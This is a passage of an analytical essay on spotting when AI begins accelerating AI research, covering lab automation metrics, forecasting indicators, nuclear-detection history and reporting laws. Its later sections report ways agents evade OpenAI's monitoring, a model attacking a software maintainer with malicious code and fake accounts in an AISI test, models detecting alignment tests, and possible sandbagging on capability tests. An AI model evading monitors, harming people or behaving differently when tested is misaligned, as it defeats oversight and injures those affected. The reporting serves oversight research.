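The condition about causes is probably met. It requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and even METR's critics mostly dispute the size of AI's contribution. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimates into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. That is less than a doubling, but the policy does not require AI to have caused all of the doubling.

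It is unclear whether the condition about pace has been met. Twice the earlier pace would be about 30.5 points a year, only 1.5 points more than METR's main estimate. dprkay points out that two pairs of models on the graph, each probably an earlier and a later version of the same model, differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Data this coarse cannot distinguish 1.9 times the earlier pace from twice that pace, and the choice of baseline could change the estimate by much more. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable on Anthropic's own trend, but the public evidence does not prove that the threshold was crossed.

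The exact number matters more for Anthropic's obligations than for the risk. If AI has sped up research by a factor of 1.7 and is still improving, the company is in nearly the same situation as if the factor were 2.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

Other developers also report growing automation, but they measure it differently. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

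In November OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

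These rates are far below what one might expect from test scores. Todd put Mythos's time horizon at about 40 hours, but in October OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The models and tasks differ, but real research involves unclear instructions and unfamiliar systems that tests tend to leave out.

OpenAI also tracks its spending on agents relative to the cost of its staff. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. These figures show how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but not how much research it gets for the money.

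Google DeepMind's account was more cautious. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes the findings on automation in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released that month. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

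On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress in an interview. The two statements are compatible. If each improvement takes more research than the last, AI could do much of the extra work while the overall trend stayed straight. The situation may also have changed in the intervening weeks, or he may have been less careful in an interview than the company had been in its safety report.

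The companies' headline figures on automation look comparable because all three are percentages, but they count different things.

| Company | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision |
| OpenAI, October | 46% | Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed without help |
| Google DeepMind, October | About 12% | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution |

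Suppose an engineer asks an agent to build a tool, corrects it once halfway through and accepts the result. Anthropic might count this as work that Claude led. OpenAI would not count it as a task completed without help, and Google would count it as a change that needed a person. Anthropic's figure, from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, also relies on ratings by its own models. OpenAI's figure depends on which tasks researchers hand over, and researchers may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

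Measures of the overall pace are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google has a different internal index. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, while OpenAI's task figures go back only to March 2026. A company whose main speed-up came before its comparison period would appear to be progressing steadily, even if it was moving faster than a rival that reported a doubling of its pace.

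## Can forecasters name the decisive signs in advance?

Anthropic wrote down its threshold in advance, but people still dispute whether the company has crossed it. Older AI milestones are even harder to judge. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". Today's language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but greasing a car requires a robot, so the list gives no single date for the turning point.

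### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that language models had succeeded.

In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes messaging a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. An interrogator who could not tell them apart would pick the AI system half the time. The 284 participants, a mix of students and paid online workers, played about 1,000 games. The researchers told some of the models to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

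| System | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen (2026) repeated the experiment with 15-minute games for the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, and interrogators took GPT-5 for the person 59 percent of the time.

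*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one of 37 interrogators misidentified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so the two results are compatible.

Their stronger objection concerns the pass mark. They read Turing as saying that a machine passes if it fools interrogators as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman in the same game. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. In 2014 the organisers of a public contest treated this prediction as the pass mark and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. By that standard, GPT-4.5 would pass even without its persona. Whether machines passed the Turing test in 2014, in 2025 or not yet therefore depends on the rules used.

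People also disagree about what passing the Turing test means. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI system would not be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. The result is good evidence that models can impersonate people in short chats, which matters for fraud, but we can learn little from it about how close AI is to doing most human work.

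### Is general intelligence a milestone?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the social effects of AI, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not arrive on a recognisable day or have immediate effects. By contrast, the builders of the first atomic bomb knew they had succeeded because it exploded, and its effects were immediate. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, some commentators called it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

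They find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI:

- OpenAI's 2018 definition refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That depends on what companies and laws allow a system to do, so nobody can test it in a laboratory, and the answer comes only after AI has spread through the economy.
- Some researchers want a system that understands and reasons as people do. They cannot observe this directly, and systems keep passing behavioural tests such as Turing's without it.
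- A definition based on test scores is easy to check, but developers can improve the scores without making a system much more useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would not tell businesses or governments what to do. Their argument relies heavily on new technology taking decades to spread. It is weaker for AI research, because a developer can use a new model in its own research before releasing it. They accept that recursive self-improvement might bring sudden changes, and they support early warning systems for it. But a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse, so those warning systems would need signs more specific than whether a system counts as AGI.

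The label "AGI" has also caused practical trouble. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter post, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI and so end some of Microsoft's rights. In April 2026 the companies reportedly replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, which is unrelated to what AI can do but easy for both companies to recognise.

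### Questions that someone has to settle

Forecasting platforms must define milestones clearly because someone eventually has to decide which forecasts were right. They do this by writing *resolution criteria*, the conditions under which the answer counts as yes. A popular question on Metaculus is whether AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity" by a fixed date. According to AI Snake Oil, the criteria for this question are based on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

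These criteria make the question possible to settle, but they measure something much narrower than its title suggests, because a model can be better than most people at exams without being their equal at work. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, yet the company's agents still needed help with more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

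Clearer definitions would remove only some of the disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Yet according to the review, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

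The review gives two examples of signs that should make planners stop assuming AGI is far off. One is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second has the same weakness as the Metaculus question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report shares of automated work, but they count different things, so a company could pass 50 percent by its own method and fall well short by another company's.

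### What makes a sign informative

Intelligence agencies have long used lists of *indicators*, which are observations chosen in advance because they should change an analyst's estimate. Analysts write down the possible explanations or futures, list what they would expect to see if each were true, and check the lists regularly. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), former CIA officer Richards Heuer warned that evidence can fit a theory well and still be useless for choosing between theories. For example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can't tell which illness the patient has.

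A question's *value of information* is the average amount that learning its answer would change someone's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power. Researchers plan a trial to see whether extra research labour produces compounding gains. The analyst puts the probability of a positive result at 80 percent if research could keep accelerating this way, and 30 percent if it could not.

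chance of a positive result = (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40

estimate after a positive result = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

estimate after a negative result = (0.2 × 0.2) / 0.60 = 7%

A positive result raises the estimate by 20 percentage points, and a negative one lowers it by about 13. The expected size of the change is (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 13.3), or 16 points.

The table compares the trial with two other made-up signs, starting from the same 20 percent.

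| Sign | Chance if research could sustain itself | Chance if it could not | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't | Expected change | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive trial | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% | 16 points | 17% |
| Rare, dramatic event | 5% | 0.1% | 93% | 19% | 1.6 points | 2.7% |
| Event likely either way | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% | 1.6 points | 0.6% |

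The dramatic event would nearly settle the question but will probably never happen. The analyst would barely change their mind on seeing the last sign, which will almost certainly appear.

The final column shows how much of the original uncertainty would disappear on average. It uses a standard measure of uncertainty, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the estimate. This measure is highest at 50 percent and falls to zero when the analyst is certain.

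### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute used a measure of this kind to look for better signs of danger from AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by some earlier date and would change that estimate a lot. Next, they assumed one such event had happened and looked for another at a later date, producing chains of events called *conditional trees*.

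The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria. This required compromises, because strict criteria can exclude the event the interviewee had in mind, while loose ones can include other events. For example, one interviewee's worry about AI systems taking away people's freedoms became a question about 2030 with several numerical tests, including whether AI systems stop at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

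After a quick first round, eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the most promising questions. For events up to 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The most informative new question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, would remove 6.3 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 would remove 0.27 percent, and the Metaculus question on intelligence parity 0.14 percent.

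The researchers also questioned 11 specialists who were worried about AI. On average, the superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent, and the specialists put it at 17 percent. The table shows how many times higher each group's estimate would be if the event happened.

| Event | Superforecasters | Worried specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 13.4 times | 1.9 times |
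| A warning incident of AI deception by 2030 | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Revenue from deep learning passes a set level by 2030 | 2.5 times | 1.2 times |
| A costly effort to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| A machine passes the Turing test in the bet | 1.1 times | 0.8 times |

The first event would raise the superforecasters' estimate to roughly 3 percent and the specialists' to roughly 32 percent. The superforecasters' increase is proportionally larger, though smaller in percentage points.

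These figures are suggestive at best, because only four to six specialists answered each question and one person's strong opinion raised the first event's score. Every question also had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. The method measures what would change people's minds, which may differ from what predicts the outcome. The researchers suggest that once the first questions resolve in 2030, later work could check whether forecasters changed their views as they said they would.

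The results have a more basic limitation for thresholds that pass unseen, because several of the most informative signs are serious harms or near misses. A government that waited for AI to cause mass deaths would have strong evidence but very little time to act on it.

A related project brought sceptics and worried specialists together to examine why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the most informative questions for the two groups were "fairly distinct". Sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated in the real world, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions. Some tests could still change both groups' views. For example, the worried group would become less worried if years passed without a plausible set of dangerous abilities appearing.

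### Signs of a self-sustaining acceleration

Questions about extinction in 2100 have little to do with the current dispute over AI research. In 2025 METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of the effects of faster AI research. Specialists and superforecasters estimated how likely a sharp acceleration was, and how it would change the chances of major social effects. The pilot had few participants, so it is better evidence that people can answer such questions than that their answers are right.

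In January 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, listed signs that AI systems could soon improve AI software faster and faster, even without more chips. It sorted many of these signs by strength.

| Strength | Sign |
|---|---|
| Strong | Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit |
| Strong | A good randomised trial finds compounding gains from research labour |
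| Strong | Groups with little computing power keep making large contributions |
| Medium | Companies keep making up for a shortage of computing power with talent |
| Weak | AI makes programmers much more productive |

The author considers programming gains weak evidence because, once AI can write all the code, progress will probably depend on choosing which experiments to run. Much of the public evidence from 2026 is of this kind, including the 45-fold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. Strong signs are harder to find. The number of AI chips is still growing quickly, so nobody has yet seen what happens to progress when that growth stops.

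A commenter objected that even the strong signs might mislead, because an explosion may require some ability that AI systems can expand but people cannot, such as developing a thousand years' worth of theory in a short time. Measurements of human research would then provide no evidence about it. Each new model that failed to start an explosion would show only that its own abilities were insufficient, and the next might succeed. The author replied that early AI researchers will probably work much like a large human workforce, so today's measurements should be some evidence about the beginning of the process. That seems right for the next few years, when people will still direct much of the work, but it is less reassuring about later years.

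### When the same data support both sides

Experts may still disagree even with better signs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy specialists. Participants kept talking past one another because they had different ideas of how AI research works.

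In one model, AI takes over more and more research tasks, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates explosively. In a variant, AI automates the same tasks, but the research yields too little to keep progress going. Other participants expected tasks that AI cannot do to hold back overall progress, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that only they could do.

Suppose AI does 80 percent of research work ten times as fast and does not help with the rest. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 days for the automated work and 20 for everything else, so research is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI never learns to do the remaining work, research can never become more than five times as fast, however quick the automated part gets. If AI does learn to do it, that limit disappears. The 3.6-fold gain is consistent with both outcomes, so observing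 it doesn't favour either.

In one example from the workshop, models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress attributed this to a lack of general ability, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools, which they thought developers would soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, and that it may be hard to detect or rule out an explosion in advance. The workshop was small, but its conclusion agrees with RAND's finding about colleagues who share the same data.

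The report still recommends collecting better evidence. It ranks research skills in four levels, from software engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and thinking of new ideas, to directing whole research programmes. Its authors knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. AI might not succeed at those until shortly before full automation, so they suggest measuring how quickly it advances through the lower levels. That would give earlier warning, though someone who thinks research judgement is a separate kind of skill would learn little from it.

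The best reply to this objection is that people who explain the same past can still disagree about the future. In the example, an organiser could ask each side how many of the 20 days of unautomated work will remain in two years. If one side gives an 80 percent chance to fewer than 10 days and the other gives 20 percent, either result will be four times as likely on one side's view as on the other's. An observer who had given each side a 50 percent chance of being right would then give the first side 80 or 20 percent, depending on the result, even if neither side changed its mind.

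The two sides would also have to write down their possible explanations for a failed prediction in advance, so that neither can invent one afterwards. Someone who blames poor tools for a model's failure could name a date by which better tools should have fixed it, and someone who expects a bottleneck could name a task that AI will still be unable to do by then.

Narayanan's position suggests another possible test. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss his idea that AI systems can learn to handle real conditions only after failing in them, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. If he is right, a system trained mainly in simulations should do badly in an unfamiliar workplace until its developer has gathered experience there. If skills transfer easily, the system should do well almost at once. Toner and colleagues recommend measuring this transfer because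 it bears on whether automated AI research would quickly affect the rest of the world.

Published forecasts have already helped people notice one surprise. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the workshop report, forecast a range for the year's speed-up, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic was well above it. The gap does not show what caused the speed-up.

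## What can outsiders see when the evidence is hidden?

Anthropic let METR's staff in, which is how outsiders learned that the company had probably doubled its pace. Without such access, outsiders have to judge a secret programme by whatever evidence gets out. Scientists and intelligence agencies have been doing this with nuclear weapons since the 1940s, with mixed results.

### Three nuclear secrets

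#### Silence in the journals, 1942

According to The New York Review of Books, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that new papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals, concluded that the Americans must have a secret nuclear project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge the Soviet Union to restart its own research.

The silence about fission was deliberate. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* how Leo Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing on nuclear fission in 1939 and failed because a French team went ahead. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which within weeks was holding back anything sensitive.

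Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the gap because fission had been a busy subject and, as a specialist, he knew what to expect. But the gap might instead have appeared because American physicists had moved to other war work, as most Soviet physicists had in 1941, when Soviet nuclear research stopped.

Outsiders also cannot judge progress from silence. Georgy Flyorov thought Germany must be working on a bomb too, since German scientists had also stopped publishing (Linda Hall Library, *Georgy Flyorov*, 2026). After the war he joined a Soviet mission to Germany, which found that the German project had not got very far (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Georgy Flerov*).

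Flyorov's letter may not have changed much. The Linda Hall Library credits it with starting the Soviet bomb programme, but the museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet spies had separately obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

#### Radioactive dust, 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. Technicians found traces on the filters, five days after the Soviet Union had secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records, notes that this was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

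The US Air Force could tolerate so many false alarms because it could check them. More planes collected samples, two laboratories analysed them, Britain sent up its own flights, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater. Together these showed that the bomb had contained plutonium and had exploded in the last days of August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

Intelligence analysts had not expected a test so soon. In 1948 and 1949, the CIA estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date, though mid-1950 was possible. The analysts repeated the 1953 date in a paper finished three days before Truman's announcement. They had failed to consider secret reports about distilled calcium, which a factory in Soviet-occupied Germany produced and the Soviet Union needed to make uranium metal.

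The detection system worked because officials did not use the forecast to decide when to start looking. They began setting it up in 1947 and had it operating routinely by the spring of 1949. It also relied on dust from the explosion, which the Soviet Union could not keep within its borders because it exploded the bomb in the open air. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, thinks the test might have stayed secret if the system had not been ready.

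The dust could not show how many more bombs would follow. The Air Force soon estimated that Soviet bombers could already attack targets in the north-western United States, but Burr points out that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

#### Unread pictures, 1998

In May 1998 India carried out its first nuclear tests since 1974. The United States had no warning, even though its satellites were photographing the desert test site and the main party in India's new government had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons".

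Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, says American agencies examined the test site regularly but not constantly. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reports that none of the analysts responsible for images of India was on alert on the night the first clear signs appeared, because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says satellite images could have provided early warning but nobody analysed them in time.

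India had also learned what to hide. In 1995 American agencies detected preparations for a test, and diplomats protested. Many observers think the protest persuaded India to call off the test, but Best notes that it may also have shown Indian officials what the satellites could see. In 1998 they kept the plan within a small group and avoided preparations that satellites could easily spot.

The analysts' expectations made the problem worse. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes a CIA paper from 13 April 1998 that barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. The agencies had also failed to predict India's 1974 test, and had then drawn up recommendations that included making sure specialists examined the satellite images analysts requested.

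The planes flew in 1949 regardless of what the analysts believed, but in 1998 the analysts' belief that India would not test affected how closely anyone looked, so the lack of a warning mostly confirmed what they already thought. Anyone watching for a threshold in AI should therefore set a schedule of checks in advance and keep to it even when a crossing seems unlikely.

### What internal models hide

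Public benchmarks mostly cover released models, so they can miss progress inside companies. Toner and colleagues warn that if research accelerates, the gap between public and internal systems may widen. In the worst case they describe, research accelerates enormously inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside.

A growing delay between finishing and releasing models can hide even a doubling in a company's pace of progress. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 15 points a year on some index, and the company releases each model two months after finishing it. The internal pace then doubles to 30 points a year, but over the next 12 months the delay grows to eight months. At the end of that year, the latest public model is one the company finished four months after the pace doubled.

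public gain = (2/12 × 15) + (4/12 × 30) = 12.5 points

Outsiders would see progress slow from 15 points a year to 12.5. They could also make the opposite mistake, since a company that shortens the delay will seem to speed up. Companies do change their release policies. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, so its public scores could stop rising while its research continued.

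### Traces that remain outside

A company can keep its models private, but it still needs buildings, money and staff.

| Trace | What outsiders can learn | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Roughly how many chips a company can run | How much of the capacity goes to research |
| Spending | Whether total costs are rising | Whether the money buys research or serves customers |
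| Hiring | Which skills a company is looking for | Whether fewer vacancies mean automation or a tighter budget |
| Publications | Which subjects its researchers discuss openly | Whether a gap means secrecy or a change of interest |
| Securities filings | Which risks the company thinks investors should know about | How likely those risks are |

Computing capacity is the closest match to the dust of 1949, because large data centres are hard to hide. Researchers can study them from satellite images, building permits and power supplies. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Such estimates can rule out some claims, since a company can't train a model on chips it doesn't have. They are much less useful for detecting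 automated research, because a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments.

Flyorov's method is harder to use on AI companies, because they have kept their best methods secret for years. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data. Another company's silence is therefore weak evidence of a new development. It would be more informative if a company's researchers suddenly stopped writing about a subject they used to cover.

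Suppose a company has been publishing an average of four papers a quarter on some subject, at random times. The chance of a quarter with no papers is about 2 percent (e⁻⁴), so an empty quarter deserves attention. But someone who watches 50 such subjects should expect about one to have no papers each quarter by chance. As with Chow's test for a change of pace, the evidence is much stronger if the observer chose the subject beforehand. Even then, the researchers may have lost interest or moved to another company.

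Securities filings are useful evidence because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold appeared in one. But companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, as protection against later lawsuits. A warning in a filing therefore shows little more than that the company takes the possibility seriously enough to mention it.

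Outsiders can also look for public results of AI research, as METR did with software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms. This works only if companies use their strongest models on problems that other people can see.

### What different kinds of access can establish

Anyone can check published data. Once OpenAI released its loss figures, METR could fit trend lines to them and critics could propose other explanations within weeks. But OpenAI decided what to measure, what to include and when to publish, and outsiders still couldn't tell what had caused the change.

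Deep access can uncover facts that a company would not have published or did not know. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs with its most capable models.

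But readers have to take the redacted evidence on trust, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Redactions can also change what readers conclude. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low, examples left out of the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A visit also covers only one company during one period. METR tested OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July, and the public read about the tests three months later.

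Government testers can run tests that a company might not choose to run. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking switched off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute could then replay the scenario with small changes to see what affected the model's behaviour.

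That test showed that the model could carry out such an attack and would do so in some conditions. It could not show how often the model would do so in ordinary use with the safeguards on, or whether Anthropic was developing models faster than before. Judging the speed of development requires the company's records as well as the model.

All these kinds of access need the developer's agreement. American planes collected the Soviet Union's dust without its agreement, which made the evidence hard to manipulate. For AI, the evidence that developers control least, such as the size of their data centres, is also the least useful for judging whether AI is speeding up research. To learn of a crossing, outsiders will probably need regular access that a company cannot withdraw when the results are awkward.

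### When the tests stop working

Even someone with full access can miss a turning point if the tests can no longer measure it. METR found in its November 2026 update on public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

Part of the difficulty is that evaluators are running out of tasks that are hard enough for the models. If a model completes every task in a set, nobody can tell from the test whether its time horizon is 60 hours or 600. If the pace then doubled again, the scores would not reflect it.

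Longer tasks are expensive because skilled people have to do them first to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates the cost of a modest set of 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR estimates that models' time horizons double every 131 days. After one doubling, a new set with tasks twice as long would take 6,400 hours.

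Tests can also make models look better than they are. METR's *Notes*, a series of research updates, reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in a well-known set of programming problems. An observer could therefore date a turning point too early by relying on scores, or too late by waiting for a test that nobody has paid for.

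#### Models that recognise tests

A different problem arises when a model can detect that it is being tested. In another of these updates, from November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds. The models often detected that the surroundings looked fake, or that a task was a *honeypot*, a tempting opportunity to misbehave set up by researchers.

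The UK institute found something similar before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment test.

This could make a clean result far less reassuring. Suppose testers give a model n independent chances to misbehave and it takes none of them. They can then be 95 percent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below this limit:

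upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model never misbehaves in 100 chances, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3 percent. But suppose the model suspects a test in 96 of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other four chances are informative about how it behaves otherwise, and the limit for those cases is 53 percent. A result that seemed to rule out frequent misbehaviour would be compatible with a model that misbehaved half the time when it did not suspect a test.

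A model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would. When the institute replayed its July incident and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Outsiders can't tell from the lower attack rate alone whether Anthropic made the models better behaved or the models became better at spotting the test.

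Researchers can compare how a model acts when its written reasoning mentions a test and when it does not, but this depends on the model writing down its suspicions. In April 2026 METR reported an experiment on how well four models could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. On kinds of task they had not trained on, the models followed the instructions 2.9 percent of the time at first and 8.8 percent after a small amount of extra training. The low figures suggest that models still found it fairly hard to control their reasoning, but the rise shows that training could make this evidence less reliable.

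A model that can tell alignment tests from capability tests could in principle behave well on the first and deliberately underperform on the second. Low capability scores would then be poor evidence that a threshold is still far away. High scores are more reliable, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one on a well-designed test.

### What developers have to report

California and the European Union now require the largest developers to report some information that outsiders cannot otherwise see. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them.

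| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million | Generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the company puts them on the EU market |
| Internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No separate regular report |
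| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay; the code sets first deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |

SB 53 is unusual in dealing directly with internal models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Developers also send regular summaries to the state, but these are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the public will get an anonymised annual report on incidents.

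However, the state learns only what the company has assessed, and the assessments concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company does not have to report how fast its models are improving, how much of its research AI does, or how far its best internal model is ahead of its public one.

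California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it outside a test to undermine its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a research model gained access to the internet without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the company might not have to tell the state.

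The European rules cover more kinds of harm. Under the code, for example, a company has five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But the rules apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. They can also cover the earlier development of those models, and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the criteria. A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the rules. This is a significant gap, because such a model could be doing the research that produces the next one.

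Toner and colleagues observed in January that the first transparency laws did not focus on signs of automated AI research. OpenAI could probably have complied with both sets of rules without publishing the loss figures that showed the February 2026 bend.

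## How can rules act on a threshold nobody sees crossed?

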